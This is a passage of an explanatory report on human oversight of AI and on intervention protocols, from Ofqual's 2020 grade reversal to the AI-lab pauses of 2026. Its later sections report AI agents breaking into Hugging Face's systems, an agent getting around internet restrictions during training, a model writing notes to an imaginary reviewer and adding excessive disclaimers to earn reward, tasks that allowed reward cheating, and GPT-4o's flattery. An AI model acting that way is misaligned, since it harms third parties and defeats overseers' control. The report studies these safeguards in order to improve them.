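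In the interviews, participants valued human involvement but wanted it to be meaningful, not symbolic. They wanted to talk to someone before the decision to explain their circumstances, and again afterwards to make an appeal easier. A supervisor who approves the AI's answer without talking to the applicant provides neither conversation. This suggests that applicants may give an agency little credit for a human check they can't use, though interviews with 43 people can't show how common that view is.

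*Power in the Loop*, a conference paper on China's Health Code, found that human involvement can lower legitimacy. During the pandemic, the Health Code app combined an algorithm with decisions by officials to assign people a risk status, which could restrict their movements or send them into quarantine. Participants in the study judged a quarantine decision in a case where they were confident that they posed no risk. They were less likely to call the decision reasonable if officials had taken part in it than if a big-data model had made it alone. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for participants' trust in local and central government.

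Ethnic minorities, women and people registered as rural residents were especially likely to consider the automated version more legitimate. Members of the Communist Party were more likely to prefer human involvement. The paper's explanation is that disadvantaged groups expect officials to discriminate against them, while party members expect to benefit from officials' discretion. People also had reason to fear that discretion. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou intervened in the system and misused the codes to keep people from protesting.

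The result should be treated with some caution because the abstract gives neither the sample size nor the effect size. Participants also had to imagine a decision they believed was wrong, which could explain the result even without authoritarian government. If software makes a mistake alone, people can blame the software, but if an official took part, the official either caused the mistake or failed to correct it. People in a democracy might react the same way. A study would need to compare correct and incorrect decisions in both democracies and authoritarian countries to find out how much of the effect comes from authoritarian government.

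### Reversing England's exam grades

In August 2020, Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, abandoned an algorithm that had set grades across the country. This is one of the clearest cases of an institution publicly overriding software, although the algorithm wasn't strictly a learning system, because it used past results but didn't retrain on its own output.

The pandemic had closed schools, and the government had cancelled the summer's exams, including GCSEs, taken at about 16, and A levels, taken at about 18 and used for university admission. In evidence published in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said that Ofqual had advised the government to hold exams with social distancing or, failing that, to delay them. Calculated grades were Ofqual's third choice, he said, and the education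 secretary chose them without consulting it again.

Schools submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm then adjusted the grades so that national results would resemble those of earlier years. It gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes, because past results are a poor predictor of grades in a class of five.

A-level students received their results on Thursday 13 August. Nearly 40% of grades were lower than the ones their teachers had submitted. Two days earlier, Scotland had abandoned its own adjusted grades, and the education secretary had responded by promising English students a new appeal based on their mock exams. Ofqual had warned that this was very risky because schools run mock exams differently, but tried to write workable rules.

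Ofqual published these rules at about 3 p.m. on Saturday 15 August. Taylor said that the education department and the education secretary's office had agreed to them. At 7 or 8 p.m., the education secretary phoned to say that the rules didn't match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about 10 p.m., and Ofqual withdrew the rules that night. The board now expected appeals to give 85% to 90% of students their teachers' grades, while a small number would miss out because they had no mock result. The board decided on Sunday evening to drop the algorithm and announced the change on Monday 17 August. Students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one.

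Taylor told the committee that the fundamental mistake was to believe that the public would ever accept the system. He gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them have a bad day in the exam and get a B. The algorithm had to produce a similar number of Bs without any exams. Each of the 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as an A student, and those given Bs had done nothing wrong and never had the chance to do well in an exam.

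The committee's chair and Ofqual also disagreed about whether the grades were fair. The chair pointed out that the algorithm had lowered poorer students' grades more often. The share of students with a C or above was 10.42 percentage points lower in the final grades than in teachers' grades for lower socioeconomic groups, and 8.34 points lower for higher ones. Ofqual replied that the final results mattered more than the size of the adjustment, and that the algorithm had reduced private schools' advantage compared with teachers' unadjusted grades. If Ofqual was right, the reversal increased that advantage, even though it made the grades more acceptable to the public.

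### Trust in the grades afterwards

The polling company YouGov surveyed students, parents, teachers, employers, universities and the general public for Ofqual between 25 November and 22 December 2020. Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021) reported that 27% agreed that GCSEs were trusted qualifications in 2020, while 75% agreed that they were trusted in general. For A levels, including the shorter AS levels, the figures were 29% and 82%. Booth's *Trust in GCSEs plummets after exams fiasco, Ofqual survey reveals* reported that 56% of head teachers and 51% of teachers disagreed that GCSEs were trusted in 2020.

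These figures are about qualifications, not Ofqual. Someone could trust the regulator but doubt grades awarded without exams, or blame the regulator for the crisis but trust the teachers' grades. Teachers also made up a far larger share of the sample than of the population, so the 27% isn't the share of the English public.

The damage doesn't seem to have spread much to the qualifications in general. The table uses figures from Ofqual's *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications* (2026) to show the share of respondents in each survey round who agreed that GCSEs are trusted in general.

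| Survey | Everyone surveyed | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 19, late 2020 | 75% | 73% |
| Wave 20, late 2021 | 73% | 66% |
| Wave 21 | 74% | 67% |
| Wave 22 | 76% | 70% |
| Wave 23, late 2025 | 79% | 75% |

In late 2020, just after the crisis, overall trust in GCSEs was about the same as the year before, but young people's trust in A levels had already fallen from 86% to 80%. The general public's trust in GCSEs fell by seven points a year later and then recovered. By late 2025, it was slightly higher than in late 2020.

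The later figures show that the qualifications kept their reputation, but not what people came to think of Ofqual's or the government's conduct, including whether they forgave it. In the 2020 and 2021 surveys, respondents were told to answer the general questions without thinking of any particular year, and were then asked separately about the exceptional arrangements. Someone who was still furious about August 2020 could follow those instructions and agree that GCSEs are trusted in general.

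### Algorithm, reversal or cancelled exams?

The 27% figure can't show whether the reversal helped or harmed trust, because YouGov asked the question more than three months later. By then, people had experienced the cancelled exams, the algorithm, the withdrawn appeal rules and the switch to teachers' grades. Nobody ran the same survey between 13 and 17 August, when the algorithm's grades still stood.

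The following year, 2021, offers an imperfect comparison. The government cancelled exams again, but teachers decided the grades from the start, with no algorithm to adjust them and no reversal. Ofqual's *Perceptions Survey Wave 20* (2022) still found that only 32% of respondents trusted that year's GCSEs, and the same share trusted that year's A levels.

| Share who agreed | In general, 2020 | That year, 2020 | Gap | In general, 2021 | That year, 2021 | Gap |
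|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSEs are trusted | 75% | 27% | 48 points | 73% | 32% | 41 points |
| A levels are trusted | 82% | 29% | 53 points | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| GCSE appeals are fair | 49% | 31% | 18 points | 51% | 43% | 8 points |

If the 2021 gap measured the effect of cancelled exams alone, the algorithm and the reversal together would account for only 7 points of the drop in trust for GCSEs and 2 points for A levels. This would mean that most people didn't trust grades without exams, however those grades were decided.

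GCSE results support this idea. Students received them on 20 August 2020, after Ofqual had dropped the algorithm, so no GCSE student received a grade that it had lowered. Yet GCSEs lost almost as much trust as A levels. If lowered grades were the main problem, A levels should have lost far more trust, unless the public made little distinction between the two.

But 2021 is an imperfect comparison. Memories of 2020 may have made people more suspicious, in which case the algorithm also caused part of the 2021 gap. By the second year of teachers' grades, some people may have worried more that teachers were too generous. Schools also had longer to prepare, which could have raised trust.

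Even a reliable estimate of the 7-point drop couldn't separate the algorithm's effect on trust from the reversal's. The algorithm might have lowered trust by 7 points and the reversal done nothing. The algorithm might also have lowered it by 20 and the reversal restored 13, or lowered it by 2 and the confused reversal by another 5. The survey fits all three possibilities, but they lead to opposite advice for an agency deciding whether to reverse a decision.

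The appeals figures are a little more suggestive. The gap was 18 points in 2020 and 8 in 2021, so people may have remembered the appeal rules that were published and withdrawn on the same day. But the question covered the whole appeals process, only people who knew about the process answered it, and the 2021 process was different. An experiment could separate the causes by having people read the same story of lowered grades with different endings, such as no reversal, a prompt reversal, or a reversal after two days of contradictory announcements.

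### Two corrections to chatbots

Companies have also corrected chatbots in public, mostly ad hoc. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, after an update made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. This reduced the problem without changing the model's parameters. On Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

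OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Test results before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

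In May 2025, xAI had to undo an intervention by someone inside the company. Users had noticed its chatbot Grok bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement on the social network X, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

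| | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | An approved update to the model | An unapproved change to the prompt |
| Check that failed | Testers' doubts didn't stop the release | Someone bypassed the review of prompt changes |
| Correction | New prompt, then a rollback of the model | Removal of the change |
| What outsiders could check afterwards | The chatbot's answers | The chatbot's answers and the published prompts |

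OpenAI explained the cause much more fully than xAI did, and included its own bad decision. xAI didn't name the person responsible or explain how they got past the review, but it published its chatbot's prompt for outsiders to inspect. A published prompt is useful only if the chatbot actually uses it, and it can't reveal a problem in the model's parameters, so publishing GPT-4o's prompt would not have exposed the faulty reward.

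Neither company reported measuring public trust before and after its correction, and no independent survey seems to have done so. Continued use wouldn't show whether trust recovered, because people may keep using a chatbot out of habit, or because their employer pays for it, even if they distrust it. The companies' own accounts are good evidence of what they admitted, but not of whether the admissions restored anyone's trust, since both companies have an interest in looking honest and competent.

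### Can oversight create trust that a system hasn't earned?

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay by researchers who study oversight, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI, DocBot, to plan treatments. One follows DocBot automatically, while the other has doctors review its plans. Many people would trust the second hospital more. They may expect a doctor to catch mistakes, explain the plan, show empathy or take responsibility. The essay argues that the doctor's presence can raise trust even if the doctor does none of these things.

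It gives the example of a DocBot that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctor replaced DocBot's answer with her own whenever they disagreed, the hospital would be right only 80% of the time. More generally, if the system's accuracy is $A$, the reviewer fixes a share $c$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $w$ of its right ones, the final accuracy is

$$A(1-w) + (1-A)c$$

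Review improves accuracy only if $c/w$ is greater than $A/(1-A)$, which is 9 for DocBot. Suppose that in 100 cases a doctor fixes five of DocBot's ten mistakes but wrongly changes nine of its 90 correct answers. Although she caught half the errors, the hospital is now right 86 times instead of 90, so patients would have been better off without her review. If DocBot improved to 98%, she would have to fix its wrong answers at more than 49 times the rate at which she changed its right ones for her review to help.

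Patients can also have reasons other than accuracy to want a person involved. A patient might accept slightly less accurate treatment plans from a hospital where a doctor listens to objections and can change the plan. The hospital would deserve that trust as long as the doctor has the time and authority to do both. If the doctor can't explain DocBot's plan or isn't allowed to change it, the patient is trusting the hospital for something it doesn't provide.

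The kiosk and Health Code studies partly answer the objection, since they show that a human presence doesn't automatically earn people's trust. The kiosk users asked for meaningful oversight, and the Health Code participants preferred no official to one they expected to be unfair. But people who want meaningful oversight may not be able to recognise it. A patient who sees a doctor sign the plan can't tell how often she changes such plans or whether her changes help.

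In-Mind cites strong evidence that human involvement makes people more willing to accept AI, and evidence that it often fails to improve decisions. None of the experiments described here measured both acceptance and decision quality in the same system, so they can't show how much of the trust was unearned. To find out, researchers could compare people's trust in effective and ineffective reviewers who look the same from outside. If trust is equally high in both, it depends on the reviewer's presence rather than what the reviewer does.

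The chatbot failures show how an accurate description of oversight could mislead people. OpenAI had expert testers, and xAI had a review process for prompt changes. But anyone who trusted the companies because of those checks would have been wrong to assume that a tester's doubts would stop a release or that nobody could get around the review.

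## Protocols for deciding when and how to intervene

With an intervention protocol, people settle questions in advance, such as whether a tester's doubts should stop a release, rather than under pressure to launch a model, finish a shift or keep a customer happy.

### The parts of a protocol

A complete protocol has seven parts, each of which prevents a different failure.

| Part | Example | Failure it prevents |
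|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Investigate any forecast error above 30 loaves | People react to random variation or overlook a real fault |
| Authority | The engineer on call may stop a training run without asking anyone | Everyone waits for someone else to decide |
| Permitted action | The manager may change an order but not the sales records | A local problem leads to a change that affects everything |
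| Time limit | The changed order lasts one week | A temporary fix becomes permanent because people forget it |
| Record | Log the recommendation, the action and the reason | Nobody can judge the intervention, and the model learns from misleading data |
| Return to normal | Restart only after testing the repair | The fault comes back, or the handover causes a new one |
| Later review | Compare overrides with outcomes every quarter | Bad rules and bad habits persist |

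An intervention protocol can fail because one part is missing. The monitor of the K2 language-model run had a trigger and a permitted action, but no limit on repeating that action, so it restarted the run more than forty times from the same step.

When an intervention's time limit expires, the system should default to whichever state is safer. When a shop manager's override expires, the order should go back to the model's figure. But if engineers pause a dangerous training run for a week, the end of that week should prompt a review of whether to continue the pause, not an automatic restart.

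### Permits and management of change

Chemical plants have detailed rules for intervention because a mistake can cause an explosion. Operators make routine adjustments when results cross a control chart's limits, and leave the process alone while results show only common-cause variation. For emergencies, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992) requires written procedures that state when a process must be shut down and which qualified operators are responsible. The procedures must also cover restarting after an emergency shutdown.

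Turning off a protection is harder than stopping the process. Suppose an automatic switch closes a tank's feed valve when the pressure gets too high, and a technician has to disable the switch to test the sensor. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *IEC 61511-1* (2016), the plant may keep running during such a bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough. For example, an operator might watch a pressure gauge and close the valve by hand if the pressure gets too high. Someone must authorise the bypass, and the plant must log it.

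Plants often control such work with a permit. In its guidance on permit-to-work systems, the UK's Health and Safety Executive says the form should include the job and its limits, the hazards, the precautions and the signature of whoever authorises the work. The form should also include arrangements for a change of shift and a formal hand-back when the work ends. Without the hand-back, the technician could go home with the switch still disabled, and the next shift would believe the tank was protected.

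Lasting changes go through management of change. Before a plant changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the American rule requires it to consider:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who must authorise it.

The plant must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up. A "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one, is exempt. If an incident causes or could have caused a catastrophic release, the plant must begin an investigation within 48 hours.

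That exemption is hard to apply to a learning system, which changes every time it retrains. The bread shop would soon stop retraining if it had to do a full review every Sunday, but with no reviews the model could change a great deal without anyone checking it. A workable compromise is to treat retraining on the usual data as a replacement in kind if the new version passes a fixed set of tests, and to review any new data source or training goal. Under that rule, OpenAI's decision to reward GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings would have needed a review even if the test scores looked good.

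### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff had earlier decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

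In August, the company published a rule that makes pausing the default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. When automated monitoring finds concerning activity, the system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
2. If the activity is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
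3. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false.
4. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools.

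The rule matters most when staff can't tell whether an alert is real. Suppose that out of 100 alerts, the teams show within half an hour that 80 are false and confirm that 5 are real. The other 15 remain unclear, and 2 of them are real. If the teams stopped only confirmed violations, they would stop 5 and miss 2. Under OpenAI's rule, they would also pause the 15 unclear activities, for a total of 20 pauses. They would miss no violations, but 13 of the pauses would be needless. Whether catching two more violations justifies 13 needless pauses depends on how much harm each violation could do.

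Even if everyone meets the targets, an activity could continue for about an hour after monitoring first detects it. In September, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions, and stopping it took longer than that. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the response was about two hours late.

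The staff may have assumed that the run didn't need to be stopped because it hadn't stopped automatically. A protocol should therefore specify who stops the run if the automation doesn't. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's later guidelines recommend alerting someone on call and automatically pausing the affected run. If that works, the person only has to decide whether to restart the run, and can take longer than 30 minutes to decide.

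A deadline can also encourage people to dismiss alerts too readily, especially if a pause would annoy colleagues. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had trouble with dismissals, though in a slower process. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissal. OpenAI's rule already requires a conclusive finding, but someone should still recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

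### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also paused much larger parts of their work in 2026. In the table, "training environment" means a task and its scoring rules that a model practises on during reinforcement learning.

| Company | What it paused | How long | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer | Strengthened and attacked its own research systems, and expanded monitoring |
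| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Fixed the fault behind the September incident and attacked its systems again |
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April | Rebuilt its review process and re-certified repaired environments |
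| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Not stated | Added safeguards and asked outside testers to follow set practices |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | Added monitoring that works during training |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Some of Anthropic's high-risk environments were also still on hold on 31 August, awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

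NDTV dates OpenAI's September incident to 2 September, but Business Standard, citing OpenAI's own report, gives 20 September. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also implies 20 September. NDTV's date is probably a typing error that dropped a zero. The wider pause may have been slightly shorter than 11 days, because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided to pause the rest afterwards. It also decided never to resume training that model, although the training reward had correctly penalised what the agent did.

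In April, Anthropic paused changes while it fixed its review process. The company had been producing training environments faster than it could check them. During the pause, it found problems in over 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks and tasks on which a model could earn rewards by cheating. It reinstated the affected environments only after repairing them.

In February, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview, a model that had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. The company returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments, because the model would probably have learned them again from the same tasks.

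### What it took to resume

Both companies based their decisions to resume mostly on their own evidence. Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, then fixed the weaknesses they found. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is useful evidence, but the agents had just found several unknown flaws, which is also a reason to expect more.

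Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined part of OpenAI's safeguards in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the fixes. Anthropic had already resumed most of its reinforcement learning when it published its account on 31 August, and was planning an independent review by METR. Neither company describes an outside body that had to approve a restart.

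Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The leaders who can reject a recommendation to keep waiting are also responsible for the company's schedule. This is normal in industry, where a plant's own managers usually authorise changes, but a safety regulator can inspect a chemical plant's records and fine it for ignoring its procedures.

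OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

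A safety case also provides a good trigger for intervention, because it states the assumptions its argument depends on. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model in the September run couldn't reach the live internet. Once that proved false, the argument for continuing the run no longer held, whether or not the model had done any damage. A company that lists such assumptions in advance can agree to pause as soon as one fails.

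### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which includes being able to override outputs and stop the system. The system must stop in a safe state, so an industrial robot that drops a heavy load when someone presses the stop button would not comply.

Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and how people use it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

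These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

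Article 14 covers authority and permitted actions better than it covers the other parts of a protocol. It doesn't specify which events should trigger a stop, how quickly someone must respond, or what evidence would justify a restart. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, gives platforms two weeks to answer a worker's request for a review. Article 14 applies to systems in use, so it wouldn't have governed the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

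### A protocol for the bread shop

The following illustrative protocol assumes that the shop's weekly forecast is right on average and that its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 loaves.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Last week's demand was more than 30 loaves above or below the forecast, or the manager knows of an outside reason, such as a street fair |
| Authority | The manager, or the owner for changes above 50 loaves |
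| Permitted action | Change next week's order, but not the model or the sales records |
| Time limit | One week |
| Record | The forecast, the order, the reason, sales and the time of any sell-out |
| Return to normal | The software restores the model's figure unless the manager enters a new reason |
| Later review | Every quarter, calculate the value added by each kind of override |

The limit of 30 loaves is three standard deviations. A lower limit would detect real changes sooner but cause more false alarms. The next table compares three limits, assuming the model doesn't adapt in the meantime.

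| Limit | False alarms when demand is stable | Average wait to detect a lasting rise of 20 loaves |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 1 week in 3 | 1.2 weeks |
| ±20 | 1 week in 22 | 2 weeks |
| ±30 | 1 week in 370 | 6.3 weeks |

At ±30, a false alarm occurs about once in seven years, but the shop may take more than a month to notice that a new housing estate has brought in customers. The protocol therefore has a second trigger, which lets a manager who knows about the estate record it and change the order at once.

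Without any limit, the manager might add each week's error to the next forecast. The standard deviation would then rise from 10 loaves to about 14, as it does for a funnel operator who corrects every miss in full. The average miss would rise from 8 loaves to 11.

After a large forecast error, the manager should look for the cause before changing the next order. If snow kept customers at home last week and has since melted, the manager should leave the forecast alone.

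When the shop sells out, the upper limit applies to estimated demand instead of recorded sales. Suppose the shop orders 100 loaves and sells out at the point when it would have made only three quarters of its sales in a normal week. Demand was about $100/0.75 = 133$ loaves, which is above the limit.

At the end of the quarter, the log might contain these four overrides:

| Recorded reason | Forecast | Order | Demand | Value added |
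|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street fair | 100 | 140 | 150 | +40 |
| Roadworks outside the shop | 100 | 70 | 75 | +20 |
| Good weather expected | 100 | 115 | 96 | −15 |
| "It felt busy last week" | 100 | 120 | 104 | −12 |

The average value added is about 8 loaves, but its standard error is 13, so four overrides can't show whether the manager improves the forecasts. The review does show that the last override was based on neither a large error nor an outside reason, so the manager shouldn't have made it. The shop could track whether weather-based changes keep failing, and stop allowing them if they do. To judge the manager's overall skill, it would have to combine several years of results.

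### Which parts have been tested?

Triggers have some of the best support. The funnel calculations show how much harm needless corrections do to a stable process, and the polymer plant's second chart helped staff find real faults. But both depend on a measurable error, so a training team can't simply use a threshold of three standard deviations to decide whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious.

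The Rainbow agent's logging error and the calculations behind bumpless transfer also provide good evidence for careful records and handovers. The evidence for ThriftyDAgger's strict rule on returning control to a robot is weaker, because its user study tested the whole method without isolating that rule's effect.

The evidence on permitted actions and reviews is more mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments support a limit on the size of changes, but only for people without outside information. The evidence from Zara that feedback changes how managers use recommendations doesn't come from a randomised test.

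Most of the support for time limits and rules about authority comes from practical experience. Retailers have good reasons to remove old overrides, but none of the studies described here compares shops that let overrides expire with shops that don't. Industry has used permits and management of change for decades. A randomised test of permits would be hard to justify because some plants would have to disable safety functions without one.

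OpenAI's 30-minute rule is too new to judge. Its August post doesn't explain why the limit is 30 minutes or report how often the teams have paused an activity. The number of pauses would be easy to collect and would help other companies decide whether to copy the rule.

### The cost of delay

A needless pause wastes time, and a missed violation may do far more damage. If $p$ is the probability that an alert is real, $D$ is the cost of a needless pause and $H$ is the harm that a justified one would prevent, pausing is worthwhile when

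$$p > \frac{D}{D+H}$$

Suppose an unnecessary pause of a few hours costs \$100,000 and a missed violation costs \$10 million. The second figure is plausible, since experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between \$4 million and \$15 million. Pausing then makes sense if the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the pause lasts for weeks and costs \$10 million, the threshold rises to 50%.

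A company can reasonably pause a single run on weak evidence, as long as it can restart quickly. A company-wide pause requires stronger evidence or a much larger possible harm. If the company saves the model's state, a false alarm delays training without losing completed work.

Monitoring uses computing power even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model to produce outputs) takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference itself, so every 1,000 processor hours of monitored inference require about 200 more. If the number of processors is fixed, they can do a sixth less of the monitored work, equivalent to losing about 61 days a year. That is more than four times the computing time lost in one two-week pause. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its computing and can use some idle processors for other work during a pause.

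Pauses can also delay research that would make later pauses less necessary. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to more secure systems. After a model's release, false alarms also affect customers. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might occasionally stop legitimate work on Astra. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks run through the API stop.

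Competition makes a long pause harder to sustain, because a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. A company under this pressure can weaken its own protocol. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it examined set conditions for halting development, but that developers may revise them over time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, then softened that commitment in February 2026. In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. Such coordination would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but someone outside the companies would have to check that they had stopped.
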